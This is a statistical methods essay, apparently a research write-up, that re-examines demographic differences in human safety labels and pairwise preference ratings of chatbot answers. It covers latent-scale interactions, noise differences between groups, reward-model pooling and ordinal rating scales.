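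The published rates also describe a typical rater judging a typical conversation, which differs from a group's overall rate across raters and conversations. On the latent scale, the standard deviation is about 0.85 among raters within a group and about 0.73 among conversations. Averaging over this variation, which a developer would need to do to forecast complaints, gives a rise from 15% to 26% for White women and from 28% to 51% for Indigenous women. With rises of 11 and 22 points, the Indigenous reaction is twice as large instead of three times.

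The evidence for the latent interaction is modest. Its estimate over the full range of severity is 0.32, with an interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.60. Homan and colleagues sensibly let individual raters differ in how they react to severity, which widened the interval for the interaction coefficient by about a quarter. But they did not let a group's reactions vary between conversations for reasons other than severity. In the "lynching tree" conversation, for example, a group may object to the allusion however severe the experts consider it. Ignoring such differences probably makes the interval too narrow.

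Severity is also confounded with phase. Each phase 3 conversation had 104 ratings, and earlier ones averaged about 66. The 153 benign conversations received 11,206 ratings, so about 31 of them must have come from phase 3. The same calculation puts about 199 of the 266 extreme conversations in phase 3. Aroyo and colleagues describe more than 40% of the phase 3 conversations as benign, but that would mean at least 140 benign conversations with 14,560 ratings. Homan and colleagues list only 11,206 for all benign conversations, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

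This mixture is less damaging than it sounds, because most raters judged both mild and severe conversations and the model gives each person a separate baseline. The estimate therefore relies mainly on how the same people's labels changed. But the model has no term for topic, so the estimate could still reflect Indigenous raters' reactions to a topic that was more common among the extreme conversations.

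The model gives a 91% probability that South Asian raters react more strongly to severity than White raters do, and an 88% probability that Latine raters do. Homan and colleagues treat coefficients below 0.05 as negligible, and the probabilities that these two groups' coefficients exceed 0.05 are only 72% and 77%. The abstract nevertheless describes South Asian and Indigenous raters as particularly sensitive to harm. Most of the support for that claim about South Asian raters comes from the comparison between phases.

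### South Asian raters and the third phase

Between phases 1 and 3, the rate of "unsafe" labels rises from 11% to 63% for South Asian men and from 7% to 13% for White men.

| Scale | Change for White men | Change for South Asian men |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 6 points | 52 points |
| Risk ratio | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Odds ratio | 2.0 | 13.7 |
| Latent scale (probit) | 0.36 | 1.56 |

South Asian men have the larger change on every scale. Their labels other than "unsafe" also fall by a larger proportion, so the result passes the stricter check, which uses two risk ratios. An order-preserving scale could remove the interaction only by making the change from 13% to 63% equal to the change from 7% to 11%, and no analyst would have a reason to use such a scale. The interval for the interaction on the latent scale, 0.55 to 1.85, is far from zero.

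The difference between the phases is therefore not a scale artifact, but it may not measure sensitivity to harm. Homan and colleagues presented that interpretation as an exploratory hypothesis and acknowledged that it relies on treating the phase as a stand-in for severity. Their severity model can be used to check that assumption. The next table shows each group's latent shift beyond that of White raters, first from phase 1 to phase 3 and then from benign to extreme content.

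| Group | Extra shift, phase 1 to phase 3 | Extra shift, benign to extreme |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 1.20 | 0.15 |
| East Asian | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Black | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Indigenous | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Latine | 0.36 | 0.13 |

White raters moved by 0.36 between the phases and by 0.57 between benign and extreme content, so they judged the change in content between phases to be smaller. If the extra shifts reflected sensitivity to severity, they should also be smaller between phases (first column) than between benign and extreme content (second column). Instead, they are larger between phases for all five groups, and eight times as large for South Asian raters. For Black raters, a clear extra shift between phases (0.26 to 0.78) nearly disappears when the model uses expert ratings of severity.

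Most of the phase effect must come from something other than severity, and differences between the raters are an obvious candidate. Phase 1 included people in India, while phase 3 recruited only in the US. Aroyo and colleagues count 21 Asian raters of all backgrounds in phase 3, so most of the 46 South Asian raters must have taken part earlier. Phase 2 seems to have contributed nothing to the estimate. The model's interval for the South Asian shift between phases 1 and 2 is −3.3 to 3.2, the same as for combinations that appear to contain no raters. The South Asian comparison therefore seems to be between a phase 1 group, probably mostly in India, and a small American group in phase 3.

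The interval for White raters' shift, 0.17 to 0.55, is much too narrow for a comparison between two separate sets of people drawn from only 48 raters, so the model must treat some White raters as having taken part in both phases. The interval for the extra South Asian shift is more than three times as wide. The interaction may therefore compare a change among White raters, some of whom took part in both phases, with a difference between two mostly separate sets of South Asian raters.

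A separate analysis, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026), confirms that location matters in these data. It used multilevel logit models fitted to the 990 conversations of phases 1 and 2. Adding the raters' cultural zone (here, India or the US) to a model that already included age, gender and ethnicity improved the fit (p = 0.005) and reduced the unexplained variation between raters by a further 6.5%. All the India-based raters belonged to a single ethnic group, so ethnicity and location are hard to separate in that group.

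It is unclear whether the change of location would raise or lower the rate. Saakyan and colleagues identified 107 conversations that a majority of India-based raters, but not of US-based raters, would probably call unsafe, and only 23 with the opposite pattern. The Indian pool was not generally lenient, so replacing it with American raters would not necessarily raise the rate. The few South Asian raters in phase 3 may simply have been strict. The topics may also have mattered, since nearly 22% of the phase 3 conversations concerned race. The number of safety questions is an unlikely explanation, because raters in phase 3 had fewer chances to give the single "yes" that marks a conversation as unsafe.

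### Women and men in three ethnic groups

Homan and colleagues report that White women give more "unsafe" labels than White men, while East Asian women give fewer than East Asian men. This would be a crossover interaction, which no order-preserving change of scale could remove. The interaction coefficient in the phase model is −0.77, with an interval from −1.46 to −0.08, so it is probably not zero.

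But a nonzero interaction shows only that the two gender gaps differ. The interaction would still be −0.77 if women gave fewer "unsafe" labels than men in both groups, with gaps of −0.10 for White raters and −0.87 for East Asian raters, or if they gave more in both, with gaps of 0.80 and 0.03. A researcher needs evidence that one gap is positive and the other negative to show a reversal.

The gap for White raters is 0.24, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.63, which includes zero. Homan and colleagues do not give an interval for the East Asian gap, but one can approximate it. The interaction is the difference between two gaps from different raters, so its variance is about the sum of their variances. Subtracting the variance of the White gap from that of the interaction therefore gives the approximate variance of the East Asian gap.

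| Group | Women minus men, latent scale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.24 | −0.16 to 0.63 |
| East Asian | −0.52 | about −1.09 to 0.05 |
| South Asian | 0.69 | about 0.26 to 1.12 |

The intervals for the White gap and the East Asian gap both include zero, but the interval for the difference between them does not. If the two gaps are treated as independent, the probability that the true gaps have opposite signs is about 85%. In the severity model, which uses fewer conversations, the East Asian gap is somewhat clearer (−0.61), the White gap is less clear (0.16), and the probability falls to about 77%. A reversal is the most likely explanation of the data, but the study does not establish it.

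The evidence for a reversal is stronger between East Asian and South Asian raters. South Asian women clearly give more "unsafe" labels than South Asian men, and the probability that the gender gap has opposite signs in the two groups is about 96% in the phase model and 98% in the severity model. These probabilities are somewhat too high, because the two groups have the lowest and highest gender gaps of the eight in the model, and choosing extremes after seeing the data exaggerates the contrast. This comparison is still the study's best candidate for an interaction that remains under every change of scale, and a new sample of a few dozen East Asian and South Asian raters could test it.

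### What the interactions add to prediction

The severity model contains 56 coefficients for interactions with ethnicity. Only three of their 95% intervals exclude zero: the one for severity among Indigenous raters and those for gender and age among East Asian raters. Even if there were no interactions, about three of the 56 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. The age result is the strongest, with a 99.9% probability that age makes less difference among East Asian raters than among White raters. However, its coefficient falls from 0.50 to 0.23 in the model with all the conversations, and the interval includes zero.

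Homan and colleagues compared their models by how well they predict a rating that was left out of the fit. The score, called the expected log predictive density, is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the omitted ratings. Adding the interactions improved the score by 25 in the phase model, from −47,374 to −47,349, and by 4 in the severity model, from −26,514 to −26,510. Averaged over the ratings, the larger gain raises the probability of the omitted rating by only about 0.03% of its value. Homan and colleagues say that the models with and without interactions have "roughly the same predictive power".

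The score improves by about 9,000 between the model with no demographic variables and the first model that includes them, but this is probably due to missing data rather than a better fit. Regression software normally drops people with missing information, and 44 raters had not reported their ethnicity. The score is a sum over ratings, so it moves closer to zero when there are fewer of them. The share of variation that the model explains does not depend on the number of ratings in this way, and it rises only from 0.588 to 0.604.

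Saakyan and colleagues also found little gain from letting the effects of age, gender and ethnicity differ between cultural zones in the 990 conversations of the first two phases. The p-value was 0.059, which did not meet their standard for significance. They found clear evidence of such interactions in only one of the eight datasets they tested. That dataset had the most ratings and was the only one whose recruiters had balanced age and gender within each zone, so the other studies may have been too small or too uneven to detect interactions.

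However, a small gain in prediction is weak evidence against an interaction. When the model predicts a single omitted rating, it has usually been fitted to hundreds of other ratings from the same person. Those ratings already indicate whether the person is strict and, in the severity model, how strongly the person reacts to severe content, so ethnicity adds almost nothing. A more informative test would leave out all the ratings from some Indigenous and White raters, then check whether including ethnicity improves predictions of their reactions to extreme content. With ten Indigenous raters, the result would depend heavily on which ones were left out.

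## Groups that differ in noise rather than preference

The probit model that Homan and colleagues fitted to the chatbot safety labels sets the same amount of noise for every group. Noise includes inattention, uncertainty about what a question means, and differences between people that the model leaves out. If some groups have more noise than others, as may well be the case, differences between their latent coefficients reflect the amount of noise as well as the strength of their reactions.

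### What a latent coefficient measures

Suppose a rater's impression of harm is a + βX + σε, where X is severity, β is its effect, ε is a noise variable with a standard spread and σ makes the noise larger or smaller. The rater says "unsafe" when the impression is above zero. The probability of an "unsafe" label is then

F((a + βX)/σ) = F(a/σ + (β/σ)X).

A logit or probit regression therefore estimates β/σ. The labels don't determine β and σ separately, because doubling a, β and σ together leaves every label unchanged. So software fixes σ at a standard value, which in a comparison of groups means assuming that every group has the same amount of noise.

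The next table shows what can go wrong when two groups have the same average impressions and the same threshold, but group B has twice the noise.

| | Mild content | Severe content | Rise | Estimated latent shift (probit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% unsafe | 80% unsafe | 70 points | 2.12 |
| Group B | 26% unsafe | 66% unsafe | 40 points | 1.06 |

Group B looks more alarmed by mild content and only half as sensitive to severity. B's rate is higher than A's for mild content and lower for severe content, so no order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction. A group difference can therefore remain under every such change of scale and still come entirely from noise.

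If each group's noise is the same for mild and severe content, unequal noise between groups cannot reverse the direction of an effect within a group, because dividing β by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Kuha and Mills (2017) show in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models* that the sign can be wrong if the noise changes with X. For example, if severe content raises the average impression from 0.84 to 1.04 but also doubles the noise, the rate of "unsafe" labels falls from 80% to 70%.

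In the findings of Homan and colleagues, Indigenous women's larger latent shift for extreme content (0.89 against 0.57 for White women) could come from noise alone if their noise were 36% lower than White women's, which is possible in a group of ten people. For noise to explain South Asian men's larger shift between phases (1.56 against 0.36 for White men), their noise would have to be less than a quarter of White men's, which is hard to believe. If the gender gap really does run in opposite directions in two ethnic groups, a difference in noise between those groups cannot explain the reversal.

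### Allison's biochemists

The sociologist Paul Allison brought this problem to wide attention in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (1999), using data on the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. In a logit regression, each additional article raised the odds of promotion in a given year by about 8% for men and 4% for women, a statistically significant difference. This could mean that universities rewarded men more for the same work. Allison's alternative explanation was that women's careers were more varied at the time, so unmeasured factors may have mattered more for them, which would add noise and shrink their coefficients. Women did have smaller coefficients for every variable in the model, 25% to 86% of the men's.

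Allison then fitted a model in which every variable had the same effect for both sexes but the noise could differ. The model's estimate of men's noise was 26% below women's. A model that let all the effects differ did not fit significantly better (p = 0.13). When Allison let both the noise and the effect of articles differ, the gap in that effect was no longer significant. But the estimates moved only from 0.074 to 0.072 for men and from 0.034 to 0.041 for women, so the adjustment mainly made the gap more uncertain.

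The method works only if at least one variable has the same true effect in both groups. If every effect were 40% smaller for women, the method would attribute the difference to noise, however large the sample. Allison acknowledges this and sees no way around it.

*Fitting heterogeneous choice models with oglm* (Williams, 2010) places Allison's method in a larger family, heterogeneous choice models, which have one equation for the judgment and another for the noise. The noise equation is usually σ = exp(zγ), where z contains the characteristics that affect the noise. Williams also applied to the biochemists a model that other sociologists had built for a different purpose, in which all effects in one group are a fixed percentage smaller. It fitted exactly as well as Allison's, so one cannot tell from the data whether men had 26% less noise or every effect was 26% smaller for women.

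Williams (2009) had argued earlier, in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, that Allison's method can have serious problems and should not be used routinely. Williams's teaching handout *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, which has the same title as Allison's article, gives a third explanation for the biochemists, which is that each further article may help less than the one before. Adding the square of the number of articles to an ordinary logit model shrinks the interaction between sex and articles from −0.038 (p = 0.02) to −0.005 (p = 0.81). This model also fits much better than the one with unequal noise, although it has no more coefficients. For these data, diminishing returns are the best of the three explanations.

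Keele and Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, explain that a heterogeneous choice model is mathematically identical to a model with constant noise in which the predictors combine nonlinearly, so a nonlinear effect can look like unequal noise. They also tested how small errors affect such models by replacing one predictor with a proxy that had a 0.90 correlation with it. The coefficients were 8% to 19% too small in an ordinary probit model and 61% to 65% too small in the heterogeneous choice model. Ignoring the unequal noise altogether made them 50% too small, so modeling it could produce more bias than ignoring it. However, the simulated noise was extreme, varying by a factor of about nine for each standard deviation of the variables that determined it. A model for two groups with moderately different noise may do better.

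### When the noise matters

Many sociologists took Allison's argument, and an influential restatement by Mood (2010), as a warning against ever comparing logit coefficients between groups. Kuha and Mills consider this a misunderstanding, because the problem exists only for researchers who want to know about the latent variable, and many outcomes have no latent variable worth knowing about. In 1951 the statistician Joseph Berkson complained that colleagues who estimated how much animals' tolerance of a poison varied might be measuring "something that in fact does not exist at all".

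Kuha and Mills examined 84 articles that cited Mood and had yes/no outcomes. None explicitly distinguished the observed outcome from a latent one. Only 17% studied outcomes, such as pain or trust, for which a latent variable could have been of interest. The others studied events such as deaths and marriages.

Mood also worried that groups differ in the mix of unobserved causes behind an outcome. Kuha and Mills reply that this mix is part of what we mean by an effect in a group. In their example, a treatment changes the outcome for 90 of 600 people in one group and 120 of 600 in the other, so its effect is larger in the second group, whatever the reason.

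A developer who wants to forecast how many people in each group will flag an output can accept this argument and ignore the noise problem, since noise affects the number of flags just as other factors do. The noise problem matters more for choices between two AI answers, because developers use these choices to estimate how much better one answer is than the other, and then train their models on the estimate. Kuha and Mills list choices between products among the cases where the latent variable, the difference in utility, may be the real object of study.

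### Choices between two AI answers

When raters compare answers, the skills in the Bradley-Terry model are utilities, u. With the noise written out, the probability that a rater prefers answer i to answer j is

P(i over j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)/σ)).

When the utility gap between two answers is 1 and σ is 1, a group chooses the better answer 73% of the time. A group with the same utilities but twice the noise chooses it only 62% of the time. Most analysts set σ to 1, and one who does so for both groups will estimate a gap of 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The second group's 38% of votes for the worse answer will look like a sizable minority with different tastes, although everyone has the same preference.

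Economists who study consumer choices have long known about this and call 1/σ the scale parameter. Kuha and Mills cite Swait and Louviere (1993) for models that assume groups have the same preferences but let them differ in noise. The assumption is useful for combining datasets, but models that make it can't test whether preferences differ.

Later research made it harder to treat noise as a fixed trait of a group. *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews evidence that noise is unlikely to be constant across people, or even within one person, and that it can depend on the options themselves. *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* compares six models, including one in which people differ only in scale and others in which they differ in taste, and notes that researchers have no clearly preferred approach. Part of the difficulty is mathematical,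 because doubling how much a person cares about every feature of an answer has the same effect on their choices as halving their noise.

Disagreement within a group can also look like noise. Suppose half of a group prefers answer i by 3 units and the other half prefers answer j by 1 unit, so on average the group prefers i by 1 unit. With ordinary noise, the group chooses i 61% of the time, almost as often as the group whose members all agree but have twice the noise.

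### Age and the rankings of 28 models

The rankings of Petrova and colleagues varied most by age, and noise could be part of the reason. They come from a hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which adds ties to the Bradley-Terry model. If η is the advantage of model A over model B for a given rater, the probabilities of the three answers are

P(A) = e^η/Z, P(tie) = ν/Z, P(B) = e^−η/Z, with Z = e^η + e^−η + ν.

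The advantage η is the difference between the two models' baseline skills plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The tie parameter ν has one value for each question, such as which model was the overall winner. All groups share that value, and no group has its own noise term.

If older raters had the same preferences as everyone else but twice the noise, all their values of η would be half as large. The statistical model could represent this only by giving strong AI models negative adjustments among older raters and weak ones positive adjustments, which would make older raters appear to dislike good models. Researchers could check for this by plotting each AI model's adjustment for a group against its baseline skill. Extra noise alone would put the points on a downward-sloping straight line.

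The rankings are better evidence of different preferences. Dividing every utility by the same σ cannot change their order, so two groups that truly rank the models differently must have different preferences. Mistral's magistral-medium ranks first among the youngest Americans and fifth among the oldest, and in the UK it falls from second to tenth. If these ranks were exact, a difference in noise alone could not explain the changes.

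Ranks are not exact, however, because models with nearly equal skills can swap places by chance. Petrova and colleagues say that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, and even magistral-medium's overall score has an interval that closely overlaps those of two rivals. Noise makes chance swaps more common. In a group with twice the noise, the models are half as far apart on the estimated scale, so the same sampling error moves a typical model about twice as many places. The average shift of 2.8 places by age therefore combines real differences with chance, and an unusually noisy age group would increase it. Shuffling the age labels among raters and refitting the statistical model would show how large a shift chance alone produces.

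Employees of Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, wrote the study. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, which describes an earlier release with 27 models, also found the most disagreement between age groups. It described the disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low, whereas politics comes slightly ahead of ethnicity in the later study. The gap between politics (an average shift of 1.5 places) and ethnicity (1.3) therefore deserves little weight. Prolific added that the demographic differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

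Prolific's leaderboard also rates how consistent each model is, using the variance of its score across the 22 demographic groups. The score is the expected number of points from one contest against each of the 26 other models, with half a point for a tie. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads every opponent by one unit scores 19.0 in a group with ordinary noise and 16.2 in a group with twice the noise. A model evenly matched with every opponent scores 13 in both. The stronger model therefore looks less consistent, even though the two groups have identical preferences.

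The rise in ties with age, from 9.7% to 12.5%, is harder to interpret, but older raters are probably readier to call a tie, which is a difference in thresholds. Because the statistical model uses the same ν for all ages, it can explain the extra ties only by smaller differences in skill. Even if the oldest raters saw every pair as even, a typical pair would have to be so lopsided for the youngest that one AI model won 83% of their non-tied votes. That is unlikely, because the software that chose the pairs favored close contests.

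Extra noise does not obviously explain the ties either. If people declare a tie whenever they perceive little difference, noise makes ties rarer in close contests, because it can make a small difference look large. It is also unclear whether age affects ties more on some questions than on others. Petrova and colleagues write that all age groups are similarly decisive about communication style, where tie rates range from 17% to 20%. But that range is about as wide, in percentage points, as the increase in ties on the overall winner.

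### What pooling does to a reward model

Developers usually pool all raters' choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The standard method fits one Bradley-Terry model to the pooled data, as if all raters had the same utilities and the same noise.

If groups differ only in noise, pooling their data does little harm. With equal numbers of choices from the 73% group and the 62% group, the reward model predicts 68%. It still ranks the responses correctly, and its estimate of the reward gap between them falls between the estimates from each group alone.

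Pooling does more harm when the groups also disagree. Suppose group A prefers answer 1 by one unit, and group B prefers answer 2 by one unit but has twice the noise. Group A chooses answer 1 in 73% of comparisons and group B in 38%. In an equal pool, answer 1 gets 55% of the choices and the higher reward, although the two preferences are equally strong. Group B would have to supply about 65% of the choices for the answers to tie. A group could lose influence this way because its members knew less about the topics or had less time for each comparison.

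Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) conclude in *The Sign Estimator* that pooling gives uncertain users too much weight and confident users too little, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. They compare the reward model with the average utility across users. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the reward model in effect multiplies each user's utilities by the average of p(1 − p), where p is that user's probability of choosing one of the answers. This average is small for users who are nearly always sure. A confident user still has more influence than an uncertain one, but not in proportion to the strength of the preference.

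In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users gain one unit of utility from an option and 30% lose more than that. If the loss is 5 units, the average utility is −0.8, but 51% of choices favor the option, so the reward model gives it the higher reward. The influence of the most confident users levels off but does not vanish, so Aouad and colleagues go too far in concluding that pooling ignores these users in the limit. In this example, the 30% lower the option's share of choices from 73% to 51%.

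The example also assumes that everyone has the same noise. The 30% would make the same choices if they lost only one unit and had a fifth of the noise. The average utility would then be +0.4, and the reward model's higher score for the option would be correct. Choices depend only on the utility gap divided by the noise, so we can't tell from them whether a confident group feels strongly or just answers consistently.

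The remedy that gives the paper its name trains the reward model to match the majority's choice on each pair, regardless of the majority's size. It recovers the order of the average utilities if individual utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. When Aouad and colleagues tested it on simulated users calibrated to real people, without imposing symmetry, disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% of comparisons to 8%. But it would not help in the 70/30 example, which is not symmetric, because a majority of choices favors the option, and it would not help the noisier group in the example of groups A and B.

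In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) allow human raters and language-model judges to use different scales. They assume that a judge's latent score is the human score multiplied by a slope, plus the effects of features such as length. Even without those features, the correction made the judges' ratings better predictions of human ratings. Researchers could also fit a separate slope for each group of human raters, but a low slope could still mean either that the group cares less about the quality of answers or that its judgments are noisier.

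### Separating noise from preference

Comparing ratios of coefficients within each group cancels the noise. If accuracy has a coefficient of β₁/σ and politeness one of β₂/σ, their ratio is β₁/β₂, whatever σ is. Suppose the coefficients are 1.2 and 0.6 in group A and 0.6 and 0.3 in group B. Both groups give accuracy twice as much weight as politeness, and twice as much noise in group B would explain why its coefficients are half the size of A's. If both of B's coefficients were 0.6, B would give the two qualities equal weight, and noise alone could not explain the difference between the groups.

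Ratios can be compared only if the noise is the same for all the pairs that a group judges. The coefficient in the denominator must also be clearly different from zero, or the ratio will be very imprecise. Ratios can show that one group cares more about harm relative to accuracy than another group does, but not that it cares more about harm in absolute terms.

Breen and colleagues (2014), whose approach Kuha and Mills describe, instead express an effect relative to the total spread of the latent variable. This gives the correlation between, say, severity and the latent judgment, which researchers can compare between groups. But a noisier group will have a weaker correlation even if severity shifts its members' judgments by the same amount.

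Researchers can also ask the same people to judge the same pairs again, which distinguishes inconsistent people from people who disagree with each other. In the group where everyone prefers answer i by one unit but has twice the noise, a rater would give the same answer both times in 53% of cases. In the group with two camps, whose overall vote is almost the same, the figure would be 76%. The calculation assumes that raters don't remember their first answer and that their preferences don't change in between.

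Repeating comparisons still does not identify σ, because someone with a weak preference and little noise can be just as inconsistent as someone with a strong preference and a lot of noise. To separate the two, researchers need some pairs for which they can assume the same utility gap in every group, such as a good answer and a copy with an obvious factual error. If group A chooses the good answer 95% of the time and group B 82% of the time, the estimated gaps are about 3 and 1.5, which suggests that B has twice the noise. Doubling B's other estimated gaps would then put both groups on the same scale. This relies on Allison's assumption of an equal effect, but researchers can choose pairs that make it plausible.

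For safety labels, Kuha and Mills's general advice is to measure the latent judgment in several ways. If raters answer at least three yes/no questions about the same judgment, and at least two of the questions work the same way in both groups, a model can estimate the noise in each group. Homan and colleagues' raters answered at least 16 questions about every conversation, so their data could support such a model if researchers kept the answers separate. The model also assumes that a rater's answers are independent of each other given the latent judgment, which is doubtful for overlapping questions, such as those about harm and unfair bias.

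Pairs with an obvious error can underestimate a group's noise on difficult comparisons, where it matters, because a group that is careful with easy pairs may be erratic with harder ones. Harder pairs would measure this noise better, but the closer they come to questions on which people really disagree, the less reason there is to assume that all groups see the same gap between the options.

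## Groups that use a rating scale differently

To compare groups, a latent-scale model must fix where raters place their thresholds and how noisy their ratings are. A yes/no label has one threshold, while a five-step scale has four, and groups may differ in where these lie and how far apart they are.

### Thresholds and response styles

On a scale from 0 to 4, the probability of a rating at step k or higher is

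P(rating ≥ k) = F((μ − τₖ)/σ),

where μ is the expected impression of harm, τₖ is the threshold for step k and σ is the noise. The ratings depend only on the distance between μ and each threshold, measured in units of noise.

Suppose three groups have the same impressions, which average −1 for mild content and +1 for severe content, with a standard deviation of 1. Group A's thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Group B's are half as far from zero, so its members use the ends of the scale more often, which survey researchers call extreme responding. Group C is reluctant to give high ratings, so its thresholds are all one unit higher than A's.

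| Group | Average rating, mild content | Average rating, severe content | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (even thresholds) | 1.07 | 2.93 | 1.85 |
| B (extreme responding) | 0.77 | 3.23 | 2.45 |
| C (reluctant) | 0.38 | 2.00 | 1.62 |

B appears to be most sensitive to severity and C least, although all three groups see the same harm. A's two averages lie between B's, so no order-preserving transformation of the averages would remove the interaction between A and B.

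C's reluctance is fairly harmless on the latent scale. A probit model that assumes shared thresholds would place C's impressions one unit too low for both kinds of content, so it would misestimate the gap between groups but correctly estimate C's reaction to severity. B's style causes a larger error, because halving every threshold has the same effect on the ratings as doubling both the average impressions and the noise. A model with shared thresholds and separate noise for each group would therefore estimate that severity moves B's impressions by four units instead of two. A model that assumes shared thresholds and equal noise, as Homan and colleagues' does, would still estimate a larger reaction in B than in A.

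### When averages change order

Averages also depend on the numbers researchers assign to the categories. Suppose everyone in group A answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, while 60% of group B answer 1 and 40% answer 5. A's average is 3.0 and B's is 2.6. If the top category counts as 8 instead of 5, B's average rises to 3.8, which is higher than A's. Any value above 6 would put B ahead. The order of the categories is the same in both versions, and the ratings don't show that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the others.

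First-order stochastic dominance rules out such a reversal. Group A dominates group B if, at every step of the scale, the share of A's ratings at or above that step is at least as large as B's share. To see why this is enough, write sₖ for the number attached to category k. The average rating is then the lowest score plus

Σ (sₖ − sₖ₋₁) · P(rating ≥ k),

with one term for each step above the lowest category. Every gap between neighbouring scores is positive, so a group with larger shares at every step has the higher average whatever the scores are. In the example, 100% of A and 40% of B answer 3 or more, but none of A and 40% of B answer 4 or more. Neither group dominates, so a researcher can put either one ahead by choosing the scores.

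The same formula gives a check for interactions between group and severity. If, at every step of the scale, severity raises the share of ratings at or above that step by more percentage points in one group than in the other, that group's average also rises more under every set of increasing scores.

However, this check does not detect response styles. In the table, severity raises the share of ratings of 1 or more by 30 percentage points in A and 56 in B, and it raises the share of ratings of 4 or more by the same amounts. For ratings of 2 or more and of 3 or more, the increases are 62 points in A and 67 in B. B has the larger increase at every threshold, so no scoring of the categories would remove the interaction, even though it comes entirely from B's habit of using the ends of the scale.

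### Treating ratings as numbers

Most researchers nevertheless analyze ratings as ordinary numbers. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert", the usual name for such rating scales. Every article that analyzed ordinal data used a method designed for numerical measurements, such as a t test. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this practice can produce false differences, miss real ones and reverse the order of two groups, and that the same errors occur in interactions.

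Reversals can happen because the scale has ends. Suppose the thresholds on a harm scale are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Group A's impressions average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and group B's average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. A sees more harm on average, but its average rating is 0.38 and B's is 0.56. B's wider spread produces more high ratings, while its very low impressions all become zeros, so they lower the average no more than mildly low ones do. In one of Liddell and Kruschke's examples, a t test on two films' star ratings gives strong evidence of a difference in one direction, and an ordered probit model like the one Homan and colleagues fitted gives strong evidence of a difference in the other.

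Averaging several ratings does not solve the problem, because the scale cuts off each one in the same way. Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered probit or similar models, and a tutorial by Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explains how to fit them with standard software.

The recommendation makes sense if the question is about impressions. Someone who wants to predict ratings can still use the averages of 0.38 and 0.56. B gives at least as many ratings as A at or above every step, so it dominates A, and a developer who has to review every image rated 2 or more will get more of them from B. But the averages don't show that people in B see more harm.

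### The dispute over happiness scales

An ordered probit model may fit the data well without showing which group has the higher latent average. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) examined surveys in which people choose between categories such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". They conclude that researchers can almost never tell from such answers which of two groups is happier on average without making strong assumptions. According to their slides, this is true even if everyone uses the same thresholds.

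When a scale has three categories and they assume nothing about the shape of the distributions, Bond and Lang rank group A above group B only if three conditions hold. Nobody in A may choose the lowest category, nobody in B may choose the highest, and the share of A in the highest category must be at least as large as the share of B in the middle one. If anyone in A chose the lowest category, that person could be miserable enough to pull A's average below B's. None of the comparisons they examined met all three conditions. Rastogi and colleagues' image ratings are very unlikely to meet similar conditions, because their averages are close to the bottom of the scale.

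Researchers usually handle this problem by assuming that the latent judgments follow a normal distribution. This works if the standard deviations are equal, because one group's distribution is then a shifted copy of the other's, and the same group has the higher average on every order-preserving scale. If the standard deviations differ at all, the two cumulative distributions cross, and some order-preserving transformation reverses which group has the higher average.

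The exponential function provides such a transformation. If x is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(cx) is exp(cμ + c²σ²/2). A positive c gives more weight to high values, which favors the group with the larger spread. When that group has the lower mean, its transformed average is higher if

c > 2(μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_B² − σ_A²).

In the harm example, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.5/(4 − 1), or one third. If each unit on the latent scale counts more than about 1.4 times as much as the unit below it, B sees more harm on average than A. (If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, a transformation that gives more weight to low values reverses the order.)

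Bond and Lang applied this to well-known results. They found that two conclusions depend on whether happiness has a normal or a lognormal distribution: whether a US program that helped families leave poor neighborhoods made them happier, and whether men have become happier relative to women.

The economists Kaiser and Vendrik reply that the transformations needed to reverse such results are often implausible. The formula supports their argument when the groups have similar spreads. If B's standard deviation in the harm example were 1.1 instead of 2, c would have to exceed 4.8, and each unit would have to count about 117 times as much as the unit below it. Hardly anyone uses a rating scale that way. Bond and Lang are right that assumptions are unavoidable, but some rankings need much weaker assumptions than others, and researchers can calculate how weak.

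For interactions, equal spreads are not enough, because they fix only the order of the groups and not the distances that an interaction compares.

### Testing whether groups use the scale alike

Psychologists call it differential item functioning when people from different groups hold the same latent position but have different chances of giving a particular answer. Measurement invariance is the absence of this difference. How much invariance a researcher needs depends on the claim. Comparing average impressions between groups requires the thresholds to be in the same places in each group. Comparing reactions to severity on the latent scale only requires the distances between thresholds to be the same in each group, which is why group C caused fewer problems than group B.

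A test for differential item functioning compares groups' answers to one question after matching people by their answers to other questions. If two groups answer alike on questions about insults, threats and violence, but one gives higher ratings on a question about stereotypes, then the stereotype question functions differently for the two groups. If one group's thresholds were lower by the same amount on all the questions, the test would not detect the difference, because it compares the questions only with each other.

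In educational testing, such a difference usually counts as a fault in the question, but in AI ratings it may be what the researcher wants to measure. People often targeted by a stereotype may see more harm in it than others do, and a researcher who deletes the question to achieve invariance would remove their view from the data.

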